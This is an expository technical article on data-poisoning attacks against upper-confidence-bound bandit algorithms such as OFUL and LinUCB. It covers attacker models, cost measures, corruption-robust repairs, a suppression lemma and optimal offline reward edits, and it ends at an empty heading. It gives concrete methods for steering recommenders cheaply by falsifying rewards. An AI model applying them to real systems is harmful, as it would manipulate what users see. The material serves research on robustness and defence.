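# Data poisoning of OFUL and other upper-confidence-bound bandit algorithms

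## Linear bandits, OFUL and the attacker's aims

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one option from a set and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Bandit algorithms pick news articles, advertisements and search results, and some allocate medical treatments. They learn from rewards that reach them through browsers, logs and data pipelines, so anyone who can falsify those data, which is called data poisoning, can influence what the algorithm chooses next. OFUL ("optimism in the face of uncertainty linear bandit algorithm") is a standard algorithm for problems in which rewards depend linearly on known features. It belongs to a family of algorithms that rank options by an upper confidence bound, the highest reward each option could plausibly have given the data so far.

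### The bandit problem

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats the choice of stories for Yahoo's front page as a bandit problem, and much of the literature uses this as its running example. When a reader arrives, the site has some information about her and shows her one article from the current pool. The reward is 1 if she clicks and 0 if she does not. Each visit is a round, each article is an arm, and the context is the feature vector that describes the reader, or the reader together with the article. The total number of rounds is the horizon, T. On a log of over 33 million events, the paper's algorithm, LinUCB, which uses contexts, drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored them.

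The site never finds out whether the reader would have clicked on a different article. An algorithm that always shows the article with the best record so far may therefore settle on a mediocre one, because a better article happened to get few clicks in its first few showings and was never shown again. To avoid this, the algorithm has to use some rounds to try arms that look worse (exploration) and most rounds on arms that look good (exploitation).

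The usual measure of this trade-off is regret, the expected reward lost over T rounds compared with always choosing the best arm for the current context. If two articles have click rates of 5% and 4%, and an algorithm shows the worse one 10,000 times, its regret is 100 clicks. A good algorithm has sublinear regret, written o(T), which means that total regret grows more slowly than T and the average loss per round tends to zero. If the set of arms is fixed and one arm is clearly best, sublinear regret also means that the algorithm chooses all the other arms in a share of rounds that tends to zero, a property that attackers rely on heavily.

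UCB is the simplest member of the family and uses no contexts. There are several variants; the one that Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* tries every arm once and from then on chooses, in round t, the arm i with the highest index

$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average of the rewards seen from arm i so far, $N_i$ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen it, and σ measures the noise in the rewards. (Formally the noise is σ-sub-Gaussian, which means that large deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.) The second term is the exploration bonus. With σ = 0.1 in round 10,000, an arm with ten trials has a bonus of about 0.29 and an arm with a thousand trials a bonus of about 0.03. The little-tried arm therefore wins even if its average is a quarter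 of a point lower. Each further trial shrinks its bonus, and if the average stays low the arm drops out of contention until log t has crept up enough to give it another turn. The resulting regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

### How OFUL works

UCB learns about each arm separately, which is wasteful when there are thousands of articles and many of them resemble one another. A linear bandit assumes that features carry over. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári set out OFUL for this setting in 2011, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. In round t the algorithm faces a set $D_t$ of arms, each of them a vector of d features. It chooses one, $X_t$, and sees the reward

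$$Y_t = \langle X_t, \theta_*\rangle + \eta_t .$$

Here $\theta_*$ is an unknown vector of d coefficients, the same for all arms and rounds, and $\eta_t$ is noise with mean zero given everything that happened before. A falsified reward breaks the zero-mean assumption. The set of arms may change from round to round.

The algorithm first needs an estimate of $\theta_*$, and gets it by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large coefficients:

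$$\hat\theta_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t} X_s Y_s, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s=1}^{t} X_s X_s^{\top}.$$

The matrix $V_t$ summarizes the arms the algorithm has chosen so far. Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the algorithm has chosen the arm (1, 0) 99 times and no other arm. Then $V_t$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The data contain a lot of information about the first coefficient and none about the second. The quantity $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}$ measures the uncertainty about an arm x. In this example, it is 0.1 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1).

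Around the estimate OFUL draws a confidence ellipsoid, a region that contains the true vector with probability at least 1 − δ in all rounds at once:

$$C_t = \left\{\theta : \|\hat\theta_t - \theta\|_{V_t} \le \sqrt{\beta_t}\right\}, \qquad \sqrt{\beta_t} = \sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}\det(\lambda I)^{-1/2}}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S .$$

S is an upper bound, fixed in advance, on the length of $\theta_*$. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that past arms have covered and wide elsewhere. Its radius $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{d \log t}$. The rewards are used directly only in the estimate $\hat\theta_t$, since $V_t$ and the radius are computed from the features of the chosen arms.

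The main technical contribution was constructing this region correctly. The algorithm's choice of arms depends on earlier rewards, so the observations are not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues remark that several earlier papers, including one by Li and colleagues, made errors by overlooking this dependence. Their own proof relies on a new inequality for martingales, which are random sequences whose next change averages zero given everything before it.

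The choice itself is optimistic. Among all pairs of an available arm x and a vector θ in the ellipsoid, OFUL looks for the pair with the highest predicted reward $\langle x,\theta\rangle$, and chooses that arm. The maximum over the ellipsoid has a closed form, so the rule comes down to an index like that of UCB:

$$\langle x, \hat\theta_{t-1}\rangle + \sqrt{\beta_{t-1}}\,\|x\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}} .$$

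OFUL's index for an arm is its estimated reward plus an exploration bonus. If the arms are the d coordinate vectors (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, …, 0) and so on, the uncertainty about arm i is $1/\sqrt{\lambda+N_i}$, where $N_i$ is the number of times the arm has been pulled and $\lambda$ is the regularization parameter, and the index is almost identical to the UCB index.

Optimism keeps regret low because, as long as the ellipsoid contains $\theta_*$, the chosen arm's index is at least as high as the best arm's true expected reward. The loss in a round therefore cannot exceed the gap between the chosen arm's index and its own true expected reward, which is at most $2\sqrt{\beta_{t-1}}\,\|X_t\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$. A bad choice is possible only where uncertainty is large, and making the choice reduces that uncertainty. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that the squared uncertainties, each capped at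 1, add up to no more than about $2d \log T$ over the horizon. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a total regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average loss per round. The theorem assumes expected rewards between −1 and 1 and $\lambda$ of at least 1. This is OFUL's clean regret bound, meaning the bound when nobody has tampered with the data, and it is the baseline for every result about corrupted data.

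A variant of OFUL in the same paper recomputes the optimistic vector only when the determinant of $V_t$ has grown by a constant factor, which happens about log T times. Its regret bound is nearly the same as OFUL's, and in one experiment it needed about 350 times less computation. Deployed systems also tend to update in batches, and an attacker can exploit the hours between updates.

### One parameter vector or one for each arm

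The original OFUL paper uses a shared-parameter model, in which one unknown vector determines the rewards of all arms and the arms differ in their features. Li and colleagues start from a separate-parameter model, which they call disjoint. Each arm a has its own unknown vector $\theta_a$, and the algorithm runs a separate ridge regression, with its own matrix $V_a$, for each arm. When the arms are articles, the context can describe just the reader, because each article's vector determines how its reward depends on her features.

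When an attacker changes a reward, only the chosen arm's estimate changes in the separate-parameter model, but in the shared-parameter model the estimates of arms that have never been chosen can change too. Suppose there are no data yet, λ = 1, and the algorithm first chooses the arm (1, 0), whose reward the attacker changes from 0 to 1. In the shared-parameter model, the estimate $\hat\theta$ moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0). The estimated reward rises from 0 to 0.5 for the arm (1, 0) and to 0.3 for (0.6, 0.8), and falls to −0.5 for (−1, 0). In *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) identify this coupling as the reason why some shared-parameter problems resist every attack of sublinear cost.

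Mathematically, the second model is a special case of the first. The K vectors $\theta_a$ can be joined into one vector of Kd coefficients, with arm a represented by a vector that holds the context in the a-th block and zeros elsewhere. The matrix V is then block diagonal, so a reward from one arm cannot change the estimates for another. Rewards can affect other arms' estimates only through overlap between the arms' feature vectors, and the separate-parameter model has none.

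Algorithm names don't reliably show which model a theorem covers. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, attack OFUL with its original radius but in the separate-parameter model, where each arm has its own ellipsoid. The LinUCB of Li and colleagues is a separate-parameter algorithm that replaces the growing radius with a constant, $\alpha = 1+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$, which is about 2.4 for δ = 0.05. The LinUCB of Wang and colleagues has a shared vector and a multiplier that bounds the estimation error with high probability, so it is essentially OFUL. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, use "LinUCB" for the separate-parameter version.

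### What an attacker can change, and when

Most work on attacks concerns rewards. The attacker leaves the algorithm's choice of arm alone and alters the reward it receives, for example by changing a click to no click or the reverse. Jun and colleagues point out that this could happen in a large system where separate components select the arm, collect the reward and update the policy, and their records have to be joined. The attacker might be a seller who wants more exposure for a product or wants to spoil a competitor's campaign, someone with political aims who wants certain readers to see certain articles, or an interested party in a clinical trial who wants most patients on one treatment.

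An attacker can also falsify contexts. Garcelon and colleagues imagine malware on a user's computer that rewrites her browsing history, so the recommender receives false information about her. Her decision whether to click still produces a genuine reward, but it is recorded with the wrong features. An attacker can also tamper with actions. The algorithm chooses one arm, the attacker makes the system carry out another, and the algorithm credits the reward to the arm it chose. Finally, an attacker can invent or delete whole records. Ma and colleagues consider only changes to rewards. They mention the other attacks in a footnote, warning that the attacker's optimisation problem could become combinatorial.

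The timing of an attack matters as much as the attacker's access. In Ma and colleagues' scenario, a news site serves readers under a fixed policy all day and updates the policy at night. The attacker gets into the backend before the update and edits the day's rewards. In this kind of attack on a stored log, called an offline attack, the attacker can see all the data at once and work out the smallest set of changes that achieves the goal. The same applies to a warm start, in which an algorithm begins with a log of earlier interactions.

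An online attack happens round by round while the algorithm runs. In the protocol of Jun and colleagues, the algorithm chooses an arm and the environment produces a reward. The attacker sees both and decides how much to subtract from the reward before the algorithm receives it. The attacker does not know what will happen in later rounds, but can react to the algorithm's choices and steer it back whenever it strays.

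Papers also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Ma and colleagues assume full knowledge of the algorithm and the log. An "oracle" attacker also knows the true expected rewards, which makes the attack almost trivial, and this attacker mostly serves as a benchmark. Much of the interest in online attacks is in doing nearly as well without knowing those rewards.

### What counts as success, and what it costs

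The accepted criterion for a successful online attack is that the algorithm chooses the attacker's target arm, usually an inferior one, in all but o(T) rounds while the attack cost is also o(T). Garcelon and colleagues allow a set of target arms. Wang and colleagues also require the attack to work for every sufficiently large T, rather than only at a few horizons.

The criterion needs the condition on cost because an attacker with no limit can overwrite every reward and defeat any algorithm that learns from rewards. Garcelon and colleagues note that the cost of such an attack might well exceed the victim's loss. The condition also rules out inflating the target arm's reward, the most obvious approach, because a successful attacker would have to alter the reward in nearly every round. Efficient attacks instead lower the rewards of the other arms.

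An attacker who alters a stored log may have a narrower aim. Ma and colleagues fix one context, such as that of readers with a certain political leaning, and one target arm. They count the attack as successful if the updated algorithm chooses that arm for that context. Any effect on other readers is an unwanted side effect because it makes the attack easier to spot.

Attack cost has two common measures. One is the total size of the changes, $\sum_t |\Delta_t|$, where $\Delta_t$ is the amount the attacker adds to the reward in round t; for contexts, it is the summed length of the changes to the vectors. The other is the number of false records, which suits an attacker who must pay for each fake account or fake click regardless of its content. A hundred changes of 0.1 have the same total size as a single change of 10, but they need a hundred false records instead of one. Ma and colleagues use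 a variant of the first measure, the sum of the squared changes, which is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second and so favours many small changes over a few large ones. If rewards are clicks and must stay 0 or 1, every change has size 1, so all three measures agree.

Work on defences uses the same quantity under the name corruption level, C. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) defines C as the total size of all changes to the rewards over the horizon, and a defence's guarantee bounds how fast regret grows with C. According to *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025), the idea of limiting the adversary to such a budget goes back to 2018 work by Lykouris and colleagues on bandits without contexts. An attack that succeeds with an attack cost of log T therefore has C of order log T and can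 be compared directly with a defence's guarantee.

Whether a guarantee applies to a given attack also depends on the order of moves. A weak adversary fixes the corruption of a round before the algorithm's choice in that round is known, while a strong adversary fixes it afterwards. Garcelon and colleagues use this distinction to separate their attacks from earlier work on robust algorithms, where the adversary moves first. The attackers of Jun and colleagues are strong in this sense, as is the one in Zuo (2020), *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, who sees the arm and the reward before corrupting anything. The difference matters most for algorithms that randomise. OFUL randomises only to break ties, so an adversary who knows the past data and the current arms can compute OFUL's next choice in advance and loses little by moving first.

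The words "weak" and "strong" have a second, unrelated use in this literature. Ma and colleagues call an attack weak if the target arm ends up with the highest index for the chosen context by any amount, and strong if it leads every other arm by at least some ε > 0 that the attacker sets. They need the margin because without it the permissible changes do not form a closed set, and there may be no smallest change that succeeds. Both kinds of attack edit a log after all choices have been made, so the adversary is strong in both cases in the sense that concerns the order of moves. "Attack with a margin" is a safer name for their strong attack.

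## How false rewards get past OFUL's confidence bounds

OFUL's confidence ellipsoid accounts for noise that averages out over many rounds. An attacker's changes to the rewards don't have to average out, and the ellipsoid's formula has no term that widens it to account for them.

### The error in the estimate

Suppose an attacker adds $c_s$ to the reward of round s, with $c_s = 0$ in the rounds it leaves alone. OFUL then receives $Y_s = \langle X_s,\theta_*\rangle + \eta_s + c_s$. Ridge regression is linear in the rewards, so for a given sequence of choices the estimate is the one that clean rewards would have produced, plus an error:

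$$\hat\theta_t = \hat\theta_t^{\,\text{clean}} + V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t} X_s c_s .$$

The predicted reward of an arm x therefore moves by $x^\top V_t^{-1}\sum_s X_s c_s$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to each term of the sum, gives

$$\left|x^\top V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t} X_s c_s\right| \le \|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}\sum_{s=1}^{t} |c_s|\,\|X_s\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

Changing a reward by a given amount can do more damage on an arm the algorithm has rarely tried. Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and OFUL has chosen the arm (1, 0) 99 times and the arm (0, 1) once. $V_t$ is then diagonal with entries 100 and 2. Adding 1 to one of the 99 rewards for (1, 0) raises that arm's estimate by 0.01, while adding 1 to the only reward for (0, 1) raises its estimate by 0.5.

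In a live system, the false rewards also change the algorithm's later choices, which in turn change $V_t$. The formula still holds, but its "clean" estimate is based on the choices the algorithm made under attack, which may differ from those it would have made otherwise.

### A bonus that shrinks as if the data were clean

*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011), a forerunner of the OFUL paper, proves the bound on the accumulated noise, $\|\sum_s X_s\eta_s\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, from which the radius $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ is built. Both the bound and the radius depend only on features, so even strange rewards can enlarge them only indirectly, by changing which arms the algorithm chooses. The same is true of the exploration bonus, which falls with every trial of an arm, whether the reward of that trial was true or false.

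An attacker can exploit this with a small, steady falsification. In an example with a single arm of feature 1 and λ = S = 1, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the attacker subtracts 0.1 from each reward. This lowers the estimate by about 0.1 however long the attack lasts. After 99 trials, OFUL's interval extends 0.26 to either side of the estimate, so it easily covers the error. The half-width falls to 0.1 at about the 770th trial and to 0.03 after 9,999 trials, when the interval excludes the true value by a wide margin, ignoring random noise.

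Once the true vector lies outside the ellipsoid, the best arm's index can be lower than its true expected reward. The regret proof assumes this doesn't happen, so its guarantee of order $d\sqrt{T}$ no longer applies.

### Widening the ellipsoid

If the corruption level C is known, or at least an upper limit on it, the obvious repair is to make the ellipsoid larger. He and colleagues describe the simplest way to calculate by how much. Let L be the greatest length of any arm's feature vector. Since $V_t$ is never smaller than $\lambda I$, the uncertainty $\|X_s\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ is at most $L/\sqrt{\lambda}$, and the corruption can move the estimate by no more than $CL/\sqrt{\lambda}$ in the norm that defines the ellipsoid. OFUL with the radius

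$$\rho_t = \sqrt{\beta_t} + \frac{CL}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

therefore keeps the true vector inside with probability at least 1 − δ, and OFUL's regret argument works again with $\rho_t$ in place of $\sqrt{\beta_t}$. The uncertainties of the chosen arms still add up to at most about $\sqrt{2dT\log T}$ over the horizon. Multiplying this by the radius, which is of order $\sqrt{d} + C$ for constant λ and L, gives

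$$\text{regret of order}\quad d\sqrt{T} + C\sqrt{dT},$$

up to logarithmic factors.

This repair gives a weak guarantee because C multiplies $\sqrt{T}$. With d = 10 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the clean term is 10,000 and each unit of corruption adds about 3,200. The repair preserves the clean order of regret only while C is below $\sqrt{d}$, or about three flipped clicks. At 316 flipped clicks, the bound exceeds the number of rounds and guarantees nothing. The larger bonus also makes the algorithm explore more than necessary when nobody attacks.

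Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, proved a guarantee for a repair of this kind. Their algorithm is a variant of OFUL that gives noisier observations less weight and adds $C\sqrt{d}$ to the radius. If noise is equally strong everywhere, its regret is of order $Cd\sqrt{T}$, which is again a product of $C$ and $\sqrt{T}$. The two values of $C$ aren't directly comparable, because their adversary is weak and their $C$ counts the largest change prepared for any arm in each round, divided by a constant that depends on the range of the noise.

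*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example showing that the product reflects a real weakness of the widened algorithm, not just a crude proof. The example has one feature, a true coefficient of 1, and no noise. In the first C rounds the arms are −1 and 1, and the attacker reverses the sign of every reward, so the data fit a coefficient of −1. After that, all rewards are true, but the arms are −ε and ε for some small ε.

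Widening the confidence bounds has no effect here because the two available arms always have the same length and so get the same bonus, whatever the radius. OFUL therefore chooses between them using the estimate alone, which is negative, so it chooses the wrong arm. Every later reward is true and helps correct the estimate, but only with weight ε², so offsetting the false rewards takes C/ε² further rounds. With C = 100, T = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, that is a million further rounds, which would end after the horizon. The regret is about 20,000, nearly all of it from rounds with true rewards.

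In general, the example forces regret of order at least $\sqrt{CT}$ on OFUL with any widened radius, even if C is known. The crude bound in one dimension is larger, at $C\sqrt{T}$, but a more careful calculation closes most of the gap. The error term $\|\sum_s X_s c_s\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ is also at most $\sqrt{\sum_s c_s^2}$, because ridge regression projects the changes onto the features and a projection cannot lengthen them. If no single change exceeds 1, the error term is at most $\sqrt{C}$, and widening the radius by that amount gives regret of order $d\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{dCT}$. So $\sqrt{CT}$ is roughly the best that widening can achieve, and a better repair has to change the estimate itself, for instance by giving uncertain observations less weight.

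### Why the harm lasts

In the one-dimensional example, the algorithm still received true rewards, but they had little effect. An attack can be more effective when arms share no features, because the algorithm does not choose an arm that looks bad and so receives no true rewards from it.

The effect is easiest to calculate for UCB without contexts. Suppose a site has two articles with true click rates of 60% and 50%. The log holds 100 showings of the better article, with 60 clicks, and an attacker deletes all 60 clicks, so that article's average falls to 0. Suppose also that the algorithm has shown the other article so often that its index stays at 0.5. Clicks are 0 or 1, for which σ = 0.5 is a valid choice, so the better article's index in round t is $1.5\sqrt{\log t/100}$. It reaches 0.5 when log t = 100/9, at about t = 67,000. By then the site has lost about 6,700 clicks by showing the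 worse article.

With 200 showings, and 120 deleted clicks, the article returns near round 4.5 billion. More generally, an arm that has had N trials and whose average is g below the rival's index stays away until about round

$$\exp\!\left(N\left(\frac{g}{3\sigma}\right)^2\right).$$

The more trials UCB has recorded for the suppressed arm, the longer it waits before trying the arm again, because each trial shrinks the arm's confidence bonus. This makes sense with clean data. An article with a 60% click rate has a probability of about $10^{-40}$ of getting no clicks in 100 showings, so an algorithm that kept retesting arms with such records would waste many rounds. UCB keeps its regret low by rarely retesting these arms, so it also takes a long time to return to an arm suppressed by false rewards.

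Recovery is fairly quick once it starts. If the article gets a click when it returns near round 67,000, its average rises to about 0.01, and the round at which it becomes eligible falls to about 48,000. That round has already passed, so UCB shows the article again at once. If it gets no click, UCB next tries it near round 75,000. Since the true click rate is above 50%, clicks gradually raise the average.

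When an arm's record is falsely good, the algorithm chooses that arm, true rewards come in, and the arm's average falls. An arm whose record is falsely bad doesn't get this correction. Inflating an arm's rewards therefore takes so much corruption, while a single round of deletions can keep the algorithm from choosing a competing arm for a very long time.

OFUL behaves in the same way when its arms are coordinate vectors, but with the usual constants a suppressed arm goes unplayed for much longer. Take two such arms with σ = 0.5, λ = S = 1 and δ = 0.05. If one of them has had 100 trials and its estimate is 0.5 below the other's index, OFUL returns to it only after about $10^{23}$ rounds. The wait is longer because t enters OFUL's bonus through a term of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log t}$, where this version of UCB has $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t}$. The waiting time is exponential in the inverse square of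 that coefficient, so a coefficient three times smaller makes the exponent roughly nine times larger. A variant of UCB in the 2011 forerunner paper may never return to a suppressed arm, because its bonus depends on the arm's number of trials and not on the round. On clean data, the same bonus keeps the variant's regret below a constant with probability 1 − δ.

Li, Lou and Shan (2019) state without proof, in *Stochastic Linear Optimization with Adversarial Corruption*, that OFUL suffers regret proportional to T even when the corruption appears small. The calculation for coordinate vectors shows how this can happen over any realistic horizon, but it relies on arms that share no features. When arms do share features, true rewards from other arms can correct the suppressed arm's estimate.

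### The exponential suppression lemma

The calculation for UCB assumed that the rival's index stands still, which it doesn't. Its average fluctuates, and might fall far enough to let the suppressed arm back in early. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, remove the assumption. Their lemma covers UCB with K arms and the bonus $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$. It uses a margin for chance errors in an average of N genuine rewards,

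$$b(N) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\log\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}},\qquad 0<\delta<\tfrac12 .$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the genuine averages of all arms stay within this margin of their true means in all rounds. Let $\hat\mu_{\text{target}}$ and $N_{\text{target}}$ be the average and the number of trials of the arm the attacker favours, and let $\delta_0 > 0$ be a number the attacker picks. If in round t some other arm i satisfies

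$$\hat\mu_i(t) \le \hat\mu_{\text{target}}(t) - 2\,b\big(N_{\text{target}}(t)\big) - 3\sigma\delta_0,$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCB does not choose arm i again before round $\exp(N_i(t)\,\delta_0^2)$.

The target arm's current average may be above its true mean by up to b, and a later average may be below it by up to b, so the average can drop by at most 2b. Arm i's average and count don't change as long as UCB doesn't pull it. Its bonus stays below $3\sigma\delta_0$ until round $\exp(N_i\delta_0^2)$, and up to that point its index stays below the target arm's average, and therefore below the target arm's index. The proof holds whether the target arm is good or bad.

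With σ = 0.5 and $\delta_0 = 1/3$, the last term of the condition is 0.5 and the lemma gives exp(N/9), the same figure as before. The rigorous condition also adds 2b to the required gap. With ten arms and δ = 0.05, 2b is 0.07 if the target arm has had 10,000 trials. If it has had only 100, 2b is 0.56 and the required gap exceeds 1, which is impossible when both averages are click rates. An attacker who relies on the lemma must either wait until the target arm has had many trials or settle for a smaller $\delta_0$, which requires more trials of arm i to keep it from being chosen for the same length of time.

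The algorithm will avoid arm i until the horizon T only if the arm has $N_i \ge \log T/\delta_0^2$ recorded trials. For a million rounds and $\delta_0 = 1/3$, that is 125 trials. The required number grows only with log T, and Zeng and colleagues rely on this slow growth in their attacks with fabricated records.

The lemma relies on two conditions that a real system may not meet. First, the target arm's own rewards must be genuine, since otherwise the margin b does not limit how far its average can fall. Second, arm i must receive no true rewards from outside the system, such as reviews by customers who found a restaurant without the recommender's help. These rewards dilute the false ones. If only o(T) of them arrive, an attack can still succeed at sublinear cost, but if they arrive steadily, the attack cost may have to grow in proportion to T. The proof also treats each arm's average separately,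 and Zeng and colleagues leave the extension to contextual bandits open.

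## Changing the rewards in OFUL's stored data

Research on attacking bandit algorithms began in 2018. That August, Ma and colleagues published a method for taking control of OFUL by editing the rewards in its log. Earlier work on poisoned training data had dealt mostly with supervised learning, where an algorithm's predictions don't affect the data it receives later. In October, Jun and colleagues published attacks that target bandit algorithms as they run.

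Changing rewards in a log is easier than changing them while the algorithm runs, as *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes about reinforcement learning in general. The contexts and chosen arms stay fixed, so the attacker can calculate exactly what a change to the rewards will do before making it.

### The smallest change that works

Ma and colleagues use the separate-parameter model, so each arm a has its own records. These consist of a matrix $X_a$, whose rows are the contexts in which the algorithm chose the arm, and a vector $y_a$ of the rewards that followed. The attacker picks a context $x^*$ and a target arm $a^*$, and adds a vector of changes $\Delta_a$ to each $y_a$. The cheapest successful changes solve

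$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_a \|\Delta_a\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x^{*\top}\hat\theta_{a^*} + \alpha_{a^*}\|x^*\|_{V_{a^*}^{-1}} \ \ge\ \varepsilon + x^{*\top}\hat\theta_a + \alpha_a\|x^*\|_{V_a^{-1}} \quad\text{for all } a\ne a^*,$$

$$\text{where}\quad \hat\theta_a = V_a^{-1}X_a^\top(y_a+\Delta_a).$$

The left side of the constraint is the target arm's index in the context $x^*$, and the right side is a rival arm's index plus the margin ε. The multiplier $\alpha_a$ is OFUL's radius $\sqrt{\beta}$, which the algorithm computes separately for each arm.

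Of these quantities, only the estimates $\hat\theta$ depend on the changes, and ridge regression makes them linear in the changes. The matrices and radii depend only on the contexts, so the bonuses are constants. Each constraint is therefore linear in the changes, and the attacker looks for the changes with the smallest Euclidean norm that satisfy every constraint. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve.

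The margin ε guarantees that a smallest successful change exists, because it makes the set of permitted changes include its boundary. Ma and colleagues introduce it to obtain a convex optimisation problem, but the set is convex even without it.

The program has one unknown for every record, but its solution has a simple form when rewards can take any value. Let $p_a = X_aV_a^{-1}x^*$, a vector with one entry for each record of arm a. The changes $\Delta_a$ shift the arm's index by $p_a^\top\Delta_a$, and the cheapest way to achieve a shift of s is to make the changes proportional to $p_a$:

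$$\Delta_a = \frac{s\,p_a}{\|p_a\|^2}, \qquad \|\Delta_a\|^2 = \frac{s^2}{\|p_a\|^2}.$$

If an arm's contexts cover all directions about equally, a record's entry in $p_a$ is positive when its context resembles $x^*$ and negative when its context points the opposite way. To lower a rival arm's estimated reward at $x^*$, the attacker lowers that arm's recorded rewards in contexts like $x^*$ and raises them in opposite contexts. The attacker does the reverse for the target arm.

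The remaining question is how to divide the work among the arms. Raising the target arm helps against every rival, whereas lowering a rival helps only against that one. Ma and colleagues report a simulated example with five arms and ε = 0.001, in which the attacker wants the arm with the lowest index:

| Index in the context $x^*$ | Arm 1 | Arm 2 (target) | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
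| Before the attack | 0.204 | 0.097 | 0.959 | 0.507 | 0.818 |
| After the attack | 0.204 | 0.605 | 0.604 | 0.507 | 0.604 |

The attack raises arm 2, the target, by 0.508 and lowers arms 3 and 5 by 0.355 and 0.214, so that the target leads both by exactly the margin. Arms 1 and 4 are already below that level, so the attack leaves their rewards unchanged. If $p_a$ had the same length for every arm, the smallest attack would raise the target by the total amount it lowered the rivals. Here the two falls add up to 0.569, close to the rise of 0.508.

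### When no change works

Since the attacker can move the estimates but not the bonuses, some attacks are impossible. Ma and colleagues prove that no change to the rewards can make the target arm win by the margin in a context x exactly when some rival a meets two conditions:

1. $X_{a^*}x = 0$ and $X_a x = 0$, so x is orthogonal to every context in the records of both arms.
2. $\alpha_{a^*}\|x\|_{V_{a^*}^{-1}} < \varepsilon + \alpha_a\|x\|_{V_a^{-1}}$, so the target arm's bonus does not exceed the rival's by the margin.

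Suppose a news site describes its readers by two features, interest in sport and interest in politics, and has shown two articles only to readers who care about sport and not at all about politics. For a reader with the opposite tastes, OFUL's reward estimates for both articles are zero, whatever rewards the log contains. OFUL then compares the articles by their bonuses, which the attacker cannot influence.

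The proof has two cases. If $X_{a^*}x$ is not zero, the attacker can raise the target arm's estimate high enough to beat every rival. If it is zero, the target arm's estimate stays at zero, and the attacker has to lower the rivals' estimates one at a time. This works for every rival $a$ with $X_a x \neq 0$. The other rivals' estimates also stay at zero, so whether the target arm beats them depends only on the bonuses.

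For a context that meets the first condition, the uncertainty $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$ is the same for both arms, namely $\|x\|/\sqrt\lambda$. The second condition then reduces to

$$(\alpha_{a^*}-\alpha_a)\,\|x\| < \varepsilon\sqrt\lambda .$$

Li and colleagues' LinUCB gives all arms the same multiplier, so the left side is zero and the attack always fails in such a context. OFUL's radius grows with the determinant of $V_a$, so an arm with more data about *other* contexts gets a larger bonus in this one. A target arm with more data than the rival can therefore win there if the context is long enough, but one with less data can't.

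Ma and colleagues illustrate this with three features and four arms with one record each. The contexts are (1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 1) and (0, 2, 0) for rival arms 1 to 3 and (2, 0, 0) for the target, with σ = S = λ = ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. The attack can fail only at contexts whose first coordinate is zero. The radii of arm 1 and the target are 3.585 and 3.757, so arm 1 blocks the attack at every such context up to a length of about 5.8. These contexts form a disc. Arm 3 has the same radius as the target and blocks the attack along the entire third axis.

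More data usually removes this protection. A second record (0, 0, 0.5) for arm 1 shrinks the disc to a line segment on the second axis. If the target arm also gets a record (0, 1, 0), arms 1 and 2 protect nothing except the zero vector, and arm 3 protects only a segment of the third axis. When a system has plenty of data, the contexts recorded for the target arm and any one rival together normally span the whole space, so the attacker can choose any context except zero. Occasionally an extra record also protects a few new contexts. The line segment left by arm 1's second record extends to about 7.8, beyond the edge of the old disc, because the record also increases the arm's radius.

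The theorem assumes that the attacker can set rewards to any number. If rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, the estimates can move only a limited amount, and an attack may fail even where the theorem allows it. A possible attack can also require large changes to the rewards. Suppose λ = 1, the context $x^*$ has length 1, and the attacker wants to move an arm's estimate there by 0.5. If the arm has a single record, made in the context $x^*$ itself, changing that reward by 1 is enough. If the single record's context is only $0.1\,x^*$, its reward has to change by 5.05. With 100 records at $x^*$, the attacker has to change each reward by 0.505, and the vector of changes again has length 5.05. The arms that need the smallest changes are those with a little data about the chosen context. A larger log thus makes more contexts attackable, but the attacker has to falsify more.

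### The simulated attacks

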